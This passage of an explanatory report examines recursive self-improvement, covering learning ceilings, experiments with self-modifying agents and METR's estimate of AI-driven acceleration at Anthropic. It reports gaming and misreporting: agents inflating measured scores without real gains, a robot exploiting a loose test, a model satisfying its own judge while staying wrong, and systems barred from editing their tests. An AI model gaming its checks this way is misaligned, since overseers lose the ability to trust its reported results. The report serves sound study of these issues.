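| The average learner needs three times as many | 40 days |
| The average learner needs ten times as many | 133 days |
| 16,000 hours, but a tenth of them are experiments that nobody can speed up | 79 days |
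| The average learner reaches a ceiling below research level | never |

Slow learning barely weakens the argument, since a machine that needed ten times as much study would still be ready in under five months. But a limit on what the machine could learn would defeat the argument, because extra speed would only bring the machine to that limit sooner.

Experience with people suggests that there may be a limit to what someone of average adaptability can learn. Hall observes that many individuals "hit a wall" with mathematics or programming, while a few, such as Leibniz and von Neumann, seem to have had no trouble with any field. It's hard to tell whether the wall is a true limit or just the point where a person with other things to do gives up, because people who struggle with calculus for a year rarely keep trying for fifty.

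The ARC-AGI-3 games can't settle the question either, because 16,000 hours is more than 100,000 times as long as a typical attempt, and the games don't test whether a system retains what it learns. However, today's models have already absorbed much of the published research, so they might need far fewer than 16,000 more hours.

### Is ordinary human learning unlimited?

Hall treats the existence of a ceiling as a question about "universality", a term from computing, where any universal computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Hall asks whether there is a similar level for learning, above which a system can improve itself without limit, and whether people have reached it. If average human learning were universal in this sense, an average person could always make up for a lack of talent by taking more time.

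Human learning may have a ceiling, as chimpanzee learning does, though a higher one. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they could never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee, however long they had. However, Hall points to the scientific community, which has no obvious limit on what it can learn. Scientists have even overcome inborn intuitions, such as the sense that the ground is fixed and that "down" is the same direction everywhere. Since a machine with human-level intelligence could be run as a whole community, Hall concludes that the human level is enough for unlimited learning.

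But Hall thinks the *average* human mind may be "just below" the necessary level. A research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, on the figures he uses. He wonders whether a fast AI with an IQ of 100 would "simply get a lot of work done", while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would take off. He concludes that developers must first bring human-level AIs up to the standard of research scientists, and that there must be a community of these AIs.

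The IQ figure only weakly supports this. Hall thinks it fits the 1% of people who become scientists or engineers, but that share also depends on how many such jobs there are, who can afford the education and what people want to do. He concedes that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate.

Hall's point about a community is better. Individual scientists get stuck in their ways, and a field often moves forward because someone with a different outlook turns out to be right. His example is Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift against the views of most geologists. A thousand copies of one model would start with the same outlook and tend to get stuck in the same place, unless their developers made them differ. So copying a machine of average adaptability doesn't automatically produce the community Hall's argument depends on.

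### Copies that learn from one another

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offers a way for average learners to become much better than average. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argues that the great weakness of AI models is that they can't improve through practice, as a person does on the job. He compares using written notes to teaching the saxophone by giving each student only one attempt. After the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one, who has never touched the instrument. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the instructions become.

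If developers solved this problem, copies of one model could work in thousands of different jobs, learn each of them as a person would, and pool what they learned. Patel thinks this model, having in effect learned every job in the world, might "functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly" with no new algorithms. Inside an AI company, every copy could likewise learn from the experiments of all the others, while a human researcher learns mostly from their own experiments and from what colleagues tell them.

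Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes how pooling might work, following a suggestion by the researcher Beren Millidge. Specialised agents would do jobs, and developers would then train a central model in batches on what the agents had learned, a process called distillation.

If this worked, average adaptability might be enough. But the first requirement, learning on the job as well as a person does, is the part of adaptability with the least evidence. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would do this for any office job by 2032. In December, he expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years and to arrive gradually, with several companies achieving it soon after one another.

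Pooling may also yield less than it first appears to. Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand to learn less. The millionth would rarely see anything important that the others had missed. The limit could be even tighter in research, because pooling spreads what some copy has already discovered, and no copy has yet discovered the solution to an open problem.

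Another difficulty is the amount of computing that learning requires. In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that the learning in one human lifetime takes perhaps 3 × 10²³ computing operations, and that the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. A machine that learned as efficiently as the best people, with the same amount of computing as a brain, would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt concludes that the first good learners will probably fall short in some way, either by needing more examples than people do or by using more computing on each one. The game results fit the second possibility, since GPT-6 Astra learned in few moves but at a high cost.

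### The case for a higher threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann raised the idea of a threshold in the 1940s, when he asked how a machine could build something as complex as itself. Factories make products simpler than themselves, while animals have offspring as complex as they are. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes his conclusion that there is a critical size. Machines below this size can only make simpler ones, but machines above it can make ones more complex than themselves, and the process can become "explosive".

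He also designed a machine that could copy itself. It contains a constructor that can build anything from a blueprint, a device that copies blueprints, and a controller that runs both in the right order. Given its own blueprint, the machine builds a copy of itself and attaches a copy of the blueprint. If a random change to the blueprint makes the offspring better, later generations inherit the improvement.

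Von Neumann never defined complexity precisely or gave a number for the critical size. A living cell can reproduce, so it is above the threshold, but it can't do research. His argument therefore gives a reason to expect sharp thresholds in processes like this one, though it doesn't show that the threshold for AI research is above average human ability.

Zhang and colleagues propose a version of the threshold for AI, called the introspection threshold. They describe a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and changes the code to improve it. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs can exist. They conjecture that, within their formal model, a system can keep modifying itself only if its first version already has this structure. The structure would not guarantee that the modifications helped.

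Zhang and colleagues judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". The models can monitor some of their own behaviour, but they lack full access to a description of themselves and the authority to change it. The researchers connect this to earlier experiments, where models that revised their own answers without an outside check stopped improving after a few rounds or got worse.

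This threshold matters less for an AI company than for a program left alone with its own code. A model that helps build its successor needs to work on the training code, the data and the tests, which it can read like any other text, and the training run then sets the new parameters. It doesn't need to understand its own billions of parameters. Human researchers can't read a model's parameters either, and they have still made better models year after year. Zhang and colleagues say that what a system must know depends on which unit is being improved. If the unit is a whole laboratory, it already has a full description of how it made the last model. The threshold they describe also depends more on access than on how well a system learns, so average adaptability alone would not determine whether a system meets it.

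Yampolskiy reports a more direct objection, which he traces to a 2008 paper by Hall, that self-improvement may need "hyperhuman" ability to "get the ball rolling". People would then need a superhuman machine in order to get one. Yampolskiy guesses that the minimum ability needed is about the human level, although he doesn't exclude a lower one. He also gives an argument for a higher minimum. Human programmers have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and still can't work out how it produces their intelligence.

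The comparison with DNA understates how easy an AI model is to improve. People wrote the code that trains the model, and a small experiment can finish in hours, whereas human DNA has no author or documentation and an experiment on it could take a generation. Developers also don't need to understand fully why a change works before they adopt it, because they can measure whether the new model is better.

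Yampolskiy raises a related worry, the "Munchausen obstacle", named after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. A squirrel isn't intelligent enough to understand a squirrel's brain, and a more intelligent animal has a more complicated brain to understand. If complexity grows faster than understanding, a system may never be able to understand itself. This would be a serious obstacle if the system had to understand itself fully in order to redesign itself, but a smaller one if it improved mostly by trial and error.

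Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that no program can deliberately make itself able to solve a problem that was beyond it. He argues that if a program can produce a version of itself that solves the problem, then it could already solve the problem by producing that version. This may be true by definition, but it doesn't rule out recursive self-improvement. By the same reasoning, the engineers who built the first chess program to beat the world champion could already beat him before they built it, because they could build a program that would.

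### How much depends on exceptional people?

Differences between human researchers are a more practical problem for the claim. Patel argues that people vary enormously in how much they contribute to knowledge work: some add almost nothing, while Mark Zuckerberg values top AI researchers in the billions of dollars. In work where one weak step can ruin the whole result, small differences in reliability become large differences in value. Patel infers that comparing an AI model with the median person will overstate how useful the model is, since the best people do a disproportionate share of the valuable work.

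*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, another LessWrong essay, makes a similar argument from Albert Einstein's career. In 1905, while working full-time at the Swiss patent office, Einstein proposed that light comes in discrete packets, explained the random motion of small particles in a liquid, introduced special relativity and derived E = mc². He had not had three times as much training as an ordinary physics professor. The essay concludes that near Einstein's level, a small difference in brain design makes a very large difference in what a person can achieve.

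One reader of the essay objected that discovery is a race. A physicist slightly ahead of the others reaches the open problems first and gets the credit, so the record of discoveries is weak evidence of how large the gap in ability is. Another reader thought that Einstein was not much better at mathematics than the average physicist, and that his talent for imagining theories no one else had thought of set him apart. A third pointed out that the easiest discoveries are gone, so a new Einstein might find much less.

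If exceptional talent matters as much as Patel and the essay suggest, that partly weakens the claim and partly supports it. An average machine would contribute much less than its adaptability score implies. But an exceptional brain would also differ little in design from an average one, so a few good changes might make an average machine exceptional. One reader doubted that this would apply to AI, because developers already train AI models for abstract reasoning and have probably made the easy changes. Evolution never selected people for abstract physics, so a small change to a brain could improve that ability a lot.

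AI research also needs fewer Einsteins than theoretical physics did in 1905, because most progress, as Anthropic describes it, is unglamorous trial and error. A system with average adaptability and a good knowledge of software could probably do much of this engineering. Choosing which experiments are worth running is harder, and the difference between an average researcher and an excellent one probably matters most there. Average adaptability has not been shown to be enough for that judgement.

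### Is human adaptability even necessary?

A system that learns poorly might still speed up AI research, but Patel finds it very implausible that such a system could do the research alone. For most of a century, researchers have looked for an algorithm that learns as people do, and he doubts that an AI without a child's basic learning abilities would find it. He also points to AI companies' spending on special training in web browsers and spreadsheets, which would be pointless if they expected their models to learn such skills on the job soon.

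In his comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Greenblatt predicts the opposite order, with AI fully automating AI research before it can learn from experience as efficiently as the best people. A model can compensate for inefficient learning with far more data, more computing power and practice tasks that it builds for itself. Another commenter thinks AI will first become superhuman at coding and speed up research, and that this automated research will produce better on-the-job learning later the same year.

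Chalmers gives a reason why this order is possible in principle. His argument needs only a capacity that lets a system build others with more of that capacity, rather than general intelligence, and he suggests programming ability as a candidate. A self-improving process could then start from a system whose overall intelligence was well below the human level. In 2007, Hall predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Instead, programming became one of the first skilled jobs that AI took over in large part, well before AI could learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as most people.

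*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic had begun to improve its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025, so the acceleration dates from about October 2025. Five months later, in March 2026, the best AI score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning of unfamiliar games, was still under 1%, and by early July it had reached only 7.8%. If AI caused the acceleration, it was speeding up AI research while it was still very bad at learning such games. Its broad knowledge of code, research papers and earlier experiments could have compensated for its poor adaptability.

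That "if" is the weakest part of the inference. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's findings: METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the *current* acceleration to AI but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR did its work between August and October 2026, and by then Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5 had scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3. The evidence that AI caused the acceleration is therefore stronger for the months when models had become more adaptable than for the months when they clearly had not.

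The low scores may also understate what the models could do at work, because a coding agent at a company can usually keep notes and files, which the official harness didn't allow. But the harness probably doesn't fully explain the low scores, because OpenAI's changes to it only roughly tripled a later model's score, and a score of half a percent would still be below 2% if tripled. Anthropic's staff may also have had stronger models than the public ones, with ARC-AGI-3 scores that nobody outside the company has seen.

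People were also involved throughout. When an experiment gave a strange result or a project needed a new direction, a researcher could supply the adaptability that the model lacked. The dates suggest that knowledgeable AI with poor adaptability can speed up a team of adaptable people, but they don't show whether it could continue the research without them. That question matters more as AI takes over more of the work, because the tasks left to people are likely to be the ones where knowledge alone isn't enough.

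## What have self-improving AI systems achieved in experiments?

The third assumption is that improvements increase the ability to make further improvements. Researchers have tested this on a small scale with AI systems that modify their own code, training or search methods. Most of these systems get better at their tasks, and a few have become better at improving themselves, but none has shown improvement that keeps accelerating.

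### What an experiment has to show

An experiment of this kind can support three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The system gets a better task score.
2. The improver gets better, so it produces larger gains from the same starting point.
3. Improvers get better at an increasing rate.

The third assumption holds only if AI gets better at making improvements, and an intelligence explosion requires that ability to grow at an increasing rate. A rising task score doesn't prove either, because an AI whose ability to make improvements never changed may have produced all the gains.

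*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) recommends a "swap test" to find out whether the improver has changed. Researchers make two copies of one system, then run the old improver on one and the new improver on the other, with the same budget. If the old improver adds 5 points on unseen tasks and the new one adds 7, the new improver is better by 2 points. To show acceleration, researchers would need a series of swap tests in which the advantage grows, for example from 2 points to 3 and then to 5.

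Even the task score can mislead. When a system tries many changes and keeps the one with the highest score, part of that score is usually luck. In a system called Athanor, the first score was higher than the average of later tests for 19 of the 23 best candidates that its developers retested. The original system might also have gained as much without self-improvement by using the same compute for extra attempts.

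Few studies rule out these explanations. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies, 90 of which describe their own system as recursive self-improvement. Of those 90, 60% tested the final system on tasks that had played no part in choosing the changes, and 22% ran the whole process at least twice and checked the results. An AI assistant did most of this classification and made many mistakes. The figures were lower, 45% and 14%, in a random sample that people checked. In a separate check of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, only 4 had run a swap test with identical starting points and equal budgets.

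### From proof to trial and error

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked on self-improving programs long before language models existed. *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, 2026) begins with his diploma thesis, which used genetic programming (a method that evolves computer programs) to evolve better methods of genetic programming. From 1994 he worked on programs that could change their own learning algorithm, inside a framework that kept only the useful changes.

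Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) has the strictest rule for accepting a change. It may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected reward. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that such proofs are generally impractical, so later systems test each change and keep it if the results improve. Testing works on real programs, but a test can be wrong, which causes many of the problems in later experiments.

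*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) applied this approach to a language model. It starts with a short program, the "seed improver", which uses the model to improve other programs. It then runs the improver on the improver's own code:

> new improver = old improver applied to its own code, with a score for how well an improver improves other programs

The new improver takes over and the process repeats. The language model never changes, and people choose the tasks.

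Chen and colleagues report that when they tried different language models, the self-improved version helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. This is modest evidence that self-improvement needs some minimum ability, but it does not show how that minimum compares with an average person's ability.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it begins with one agent, the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools for running commands and editing files. Each round has four steps:

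1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A fixed procedure examines the parent's test results and code, then writes an instruction about what to improve.
3. The parent edits its own code to produce a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks, and successful versions stay in the archive as possible parents.

The archive lets the system return to an agent that looked mediocre at first but turns out to be a good starting point. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports the main result as a rise in score from 20.0% to 50.0% on part of SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. A similar system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, improved from 17% to 53% on a different sample of these tasks.

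*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) also describes two comparison runs. In one, the system had no archive and made very little progress. In the other, the original agent made all the edits, and progress did not continue. The second run suggests that becoming a better coder also made the agent better at improving agents. However, this run and the full system soon had different agents to edit, so the comparison doesn't show that a late improver would do better than an early one from the same starting point.

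An agent with a high score may also produce poor successors. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. It scored 56.7% on 60 software tasks, but it used a different model, so the result isn't directly comparable with the earlier 50%.

The gains can also shrink on new tasks. Chen and colleagues report that another successor, the Mendel Gödel Machine, raised its accuracy from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks that guided its evolution, a gain of about 42 points. The resulting harness gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two benchmarks it had not seen. Those benchmarks may be harder, but the system had probably also learned tricks that worked mainly on the original tasks.

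The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the procedure that wrote its instructions. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this limit by combining the agent that does the tasks and the agent that makes the changes into one program, which the system can edit in full. In five runs of 100 rounds each, the system learned to predict whether a conference would accept a research paper. Its median score on unseen papers rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for a system designed by people. The zero is misleading because the first version gave its answers in the wrong format. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers adapted by hand scored 0.59, but the difference from 0.71 was not statistically significant.

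In the more important experiment, the researchers gave the evolved improvers a new task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. They stopped the improvers from changing further and gave them 50 rounds to produce a better grader. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Starting grader | Improver | Median gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.00 |
| Evolved on other tasks | Original | 0.10 |
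| Original | Evolved on other tasks | 0.62 |
| Evolved on other tasks | Evolved on other tasks | 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the improver, which had learned to keep records of which changes worked and to write notes for later rounds. Both habits are useful for almost any task. This is good evidence that the improver got better, but the size of the gain is hard to interpret because some of it came from fixing the original grader's answer format, which had again caused it to score zero.

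The advantage was also mostly temporary. In a longer experiment, both improvers could keep changing themselves for 200 rounds. The systems that began with an evolved improver reached 0.64 and those that began with the original reached 0.61, not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues state that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. People had fixed the language model, the tasks, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

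### Models that change their own training

A rewritten harness can only make better use of the model inside it. Other systems change the model itself, usually by having it generate its own training data. The best-known success is in board games, where a program plays against itself and learns from the results. Such programs became better than any human at Go and chess, but they used a fixed learning algorithm designed by people, so the process that improved them did not itself get better.

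Liu and colleagues describe two similar methods for language models. In Absolute Zero, a model writes reasoning problems, tries to solve them and checks the answers by running code. R-Zero alternates between training a "challenger" that sets problems and a "solver" that answers them, so the problems get harder as the solver improves. People design the training method in both.

The gains from self-improvement loops can run out quickly. ECG-RSI, a system that revises how a model's training data is made, cut the error rate on the tasks that guided its changes from 39.63% to 21.33% over three rounds. Chen and colleagues report that the gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank each round, from 13.07 points to 3.01 and then 0.38, and that scores on three of them fell in the last round. Another system, DataFoundry, did best after two rounds, and a third lowered its score on finance tasks from 66.1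 to 58.3.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether improvers get better. Its system, MetaRSI-v1, can make training data from a model's own attempts, edit the model's harness and train the model's parameters. A scheduler chooses which of these to do next and can revise how each works. After every round, another agent rewrites the scheduler's instructions, so the improver changes as well as the model.

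The researchers used a fairly small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and had it play every role, so no stronger model helped. The only outside information was an automatic check of whether an answer was right. In the first round, the average score on four tests of coding, science and mathematics rose by 10.9 points. Making the same kinds of change in an order that people had fixed raised the average by 7.3 points.

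For the swap test, the original improver and the updated one each worked on the same system from round 1, with the same budget. The updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. The researchers then continued both series to round 5:

| Average gain in points | Original improver | Updated improver |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 (shared) | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Round 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Round 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
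| All five rounds | 20.7 | 26.2 |

The improver got better, but progress still slowed. Even with the updated improver, the fifth round added only about an eighth as much as the first. An intelligence explosion would need each round to add more than the last.

Gains may have slowed partly because scores were nearing the tests' maximum. When six leading AI models improved their own harnesses with this method, their average score rose from 80.0 to 91.3 out of 100 over three rounds, with average gains of 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points. The maximum explains less of the smaller model's slowdown, since its average was still only about 66 after five rounds.

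### Searching for algorithms and automating research

In evolutionary search, AI improves something other than itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and has language models write variations on them. It runs each variation, scores it automatically and uses the best ones to produce the next generation. People write the scoring program, so the method suits problems where a computer can measure success, such as making an algorithm faster. NVIDIA's AVO was also originally built to make algorithms faster.

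A better algorithm from such a search could make AI training cheaper and so help produce a better model. For this to become self-improvement, somebody would have to train a new model with the algorithm and then use that model to run the search. Some later systems can also change the search method itself. EvoX, for example, changes how it selects and varies programs as it runs. Liu and colleagues point out that better search results alone don't show that the search method has improved.

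The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*, from 2026, is a simpler loop. An agent edits the code that trains a language model, runs the training and measures the result. It keeps the edit if the score improves, then tries another either way. This automates the trial and error behind much AI progress, but the agent itself stays the same. People choose the measurement and the model that proposes the edits.

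Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI added a second loop that edits the AI agent doing the research. In their system, AIDE², an inner agent works on AI research tasks such as training models and improving harnesses. An outer agent reads the inner agent's code and results, then proposes a rewrite of that code. The system runs the new version on the same tasks with the same budget and keeps it only if it scores higher on data that the inner agent couldn't see.

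Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that people had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. The final AI-built agent matched or beat the human-built one on four benchmarks not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting. The AI-built agent kept several approaches going at once instead of always refining the current best, and it replaced a growing record of past attempts with a short summary, which left more of the budget for experiments.

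It also cheated less on a separate set of programming tasks, although nobody had selected for this. It raised its measured score without a matching real gain in 32% of cases, down from 55%.

The improvements did not come faster over time. The first two came within six attempts, and the other five took 79 more. This is unsurprising, since the same outer agent proposed all of them. The researchers also tested whether an evolved agent would be better at making improvements, by putting one in charge of the outer loop and comparing it with the human-built agent. Each did three runs of 50 steps from the same starting system. The average scores were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one.

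The evolved agent reached its final range after about 20 steps and the other agent after about 40, but the runs varied too much for the researchers to conclude that either was better at improving AI research agents. AIDE² did become better at AI research itself.

### Why the gains run out

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues, concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. It finds no demonstration that improvement reliably accelerates. Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in November, accepting the MetaRSI-v1 result as evidence for its setting but not as proof that improvers get better in general or that gains keep growing.

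Both surveys name weak feedback as a main obstacle. A self-improving system gets better at whatever its test measures, and the test may not measure what its designers wanted. In one robotics experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, a robot passed if it reached the edge of a sphere around its target, so it learned to stop exactly on the edge. The system kept accepting changes over 123 rounds, but the robot never completed its real task.

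The problem can be worse when an AI judges its own work. In one experiment, a model learned from its own judge. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, so a second AI judge may not be an independent check.

Self-improvement has worked mainly in coding and mathematics, partly because machines can check answers in those fields. Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 systems and found that 69% relied on answers that a machine could check. Only some AI research can be checked this way. A computer can measure whether a change makes training faster, but it can't easily predict whether a new research direction will produce useful results in two years.

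Wu and colleagues also describe problems that arise when changes interact. Training data collected before the harness changed may describe mistakes the system no longer makes, and training on it can undo progress. When performance falls, it is often unclear whether the model, the data or the harness caused the drop.

Poor testing can hold a system back as well as mislead its designers, because later rounds build on any harmful change the system accepts by mistake. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one lucky score can send all later search in the wrong direction. Repeating a whole run would reveal such errors, but it is expensive, and 73% of the self-described recursive systems reported only one run or didn't give the number.

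The last cause is that most of these systems can make only a limited number of improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and AIDE² each kept the same language models throughout, so they could improve only the software around them. Once that software has good memory and tools and a sensible search method, there is less left to improve. Tan and colleagues think a model that learns only from its own attempts is limited in the same way, because training can strengthen abilities that appear in those attempts but can't add knowledge that never appears in them. These plateaus are therefore weak evidence about whether progress would also level off at a company that trains new models from scratch, with more compute and new data each time.

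### Do people still control every stage?

El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement. By his account, every experiment had produced modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off. He adds that people designed every major new AI architecture from 2023 to 2025, and that even in evolutionary systems, people defined the goals and the permitted changes. He quotes a review by McKenzie and colleagues, which concluded that the factors that matter are "controlled by humans at every stage".

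The claim about one or two cycles was too strong even then, because the Darwin Gödel Machine had already more than doubled its score on a coding test over 80 rounds. In 2026, AIDE² accepted seven successive improvements and MetaRSI-v1 gained in each of five rounds. But El Louadi was right that gains tend to shrink, and the 2026 experiments have not shown otherwise.

He also points out that yearly AI spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. This is poor evidence of diminishing returns, because gains on any test must shrink as scores approach 100%.

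The table compares what the main systems could change with what people decided in advance.

| System | What it could change | What people fixed | Strongest claim the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The improver's code | Model, tasks, scoring | Better improver, with GPT-4 only |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Model, instruction procedure, choice of parents, tests | Better task score |
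| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the improver's | Model, choice of parents, tests | Better improver |
| MetaRSI-v1 | Data, harness, parameters and scheduling | Tests, rule for accepting a new version, top-level agent | Better improver, with shrinking gains |
| AIDE² | The research agent's code | Models, outer agent, tests, budgets | Better task score |

People no longer control every stage. In Hyperagents and MetaRSI-v1, the AI rewrote part of the method for finding improvements, and the rewritten method worked better. People still set the goals and tests in every case, and they wrote the rules for the final decision on whether to accept a change.

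Designers deliberately keep these systems from editing the tests that score them, because a system that could do so could raise its score without getting better at anything. This restriction is not a good argument against recursive self-improvement, because a system can still get better at improving itself when the test is fixed. A more serious limitation is that none of these systems designed and trained a new large model from scratch. AI companies do that with AI's help, but large human teams still direct the work.

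Human control can also decrease gradually. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a five-level scale that researchers in China proposed in September 2026 for what they call "the last AI built by humans". People lead most of the development at the lower levels, and AI systems make more of the decisions at the higher ones.

### The case for keeping people involved

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta argue that removing people from AI research is the wrong goal. They think AI and human researchers are good at different things, so a team of both should find the next major advance sooner than either alone. They point out that past breakthroughs usually combined a new method with new data. AlexNet, for example, was a neural network that learned to recognise images from ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled images.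 People found such combinations only after many failed attempts, and an AI research partner could shorten the search.

They want developers to train models specifically to collaborate on research, including choosing problems, designing experiments and working out why something failed, much as developers already train models for coding. They also expect this approach to be safer, because people who take part in every round have more chances to notice that a system is pursuing a badly stated goal. Foerster also worked on Hyperagents, so he does not object to studying autonomous systems.

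The safety argument fits the evidence on weak feedback. A person watching the robot would have seen that it never completed its task, whatever its test scores. That system's developers had to repair its harness about twice for every new skill it accepted.

The argument about speed is less certain, because Weston and Foerster offer no experiment that compares a mixed team with an autonomous system. AIDE² took eight days to match or beat an agent that people had spent two years building. But that agent also ran AIDE²'s outer loop, so the result depended on the earlier human work.

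Tan and colleagues suggest dividing the work between people and AI. They think an expert can often judge better than any current model whether a failure justifies a new training run, but would take far too long to write thousands of training examples. In a new field, they would have people make the few important decisions while AI does the rest, then hand those decisions over to the AI as the system builds up a record of what works.

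## How much is AI speeding up AI research today?

Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and AI probably accounts for most of the current speed-up. Both estimates, from METR's assessment of 5 November 2026, are uncertain, and the public can't check most of the evidence behind them. But they concern a company that trains new large models and uses each one to help build the next, which none of the small experiments with self-improving systems did.

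### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered some unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems.

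METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague checked that person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is a modest reason to think the team didn't simply find what it was looking for.

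METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most but not all of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view.

"Well-specified" means that the tasks have clear answers. News coverage sometimes left out this condition. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR is unsure how far progress on well-specified tasks carries over to other work.

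### How a steeper line becomes a speed-up

The public part of the estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. This kind of index gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, using the values that best fit the test results. Researchers can then compare old and new models even if they were tested on mostly different benchmarks.

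To measure acceleration, METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

> acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend in METR's graph at about 29 points a year. METR's main estimate is that progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year. At the new rate, a gain that used to take a year takes a little over six months.

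| METR's analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range of estimates with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The lowest figure, 1.1, would mean that Anthropic had hardly accelerated. METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes every developer's models. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later improvement look larger than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

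The calculation also assumes, as METR notes, that a point means the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. This is hard to check, especially as Anthropic's models approach the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, leaving fewer that can distinguish the best models. METR also notes that if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration.

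### One large jump, or a faster trend?

Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its Opus models, previously its largest. A bigger model can raise scores once without making later progress faster. Mowshowitz thinks one could argue from the public models alone that scores jumped with Mythos and then rose at the old rate. He rejects that explanation because the unreleased models in METR's data kept improving faster than the old trend.

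METR also rejects a jump alone as an explanation. But dprkay found that the data fit quite well with a jump followed by a smaller change in slope, which makes the trend after Mythos 1.63 times as steep as before.

The difference affects how much progress to expect next year. Suppose, in rounded numbers, that the old trend was 15 points a year and the latest year brought 29. If all 29 points came from a faster trend, the next year should bring about 29 more. If 5 came from a larger model and 24 from a trend 1.6 times as fast, the next year would bring only 24, unless the company made another such jump in model size.

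METR mainly responds that it is confident faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. dprkay was unsure whether this rules out a jump or only means that compute did not cause the change in slope. A jump would reduce the estimated acceleration but not eliminate it.

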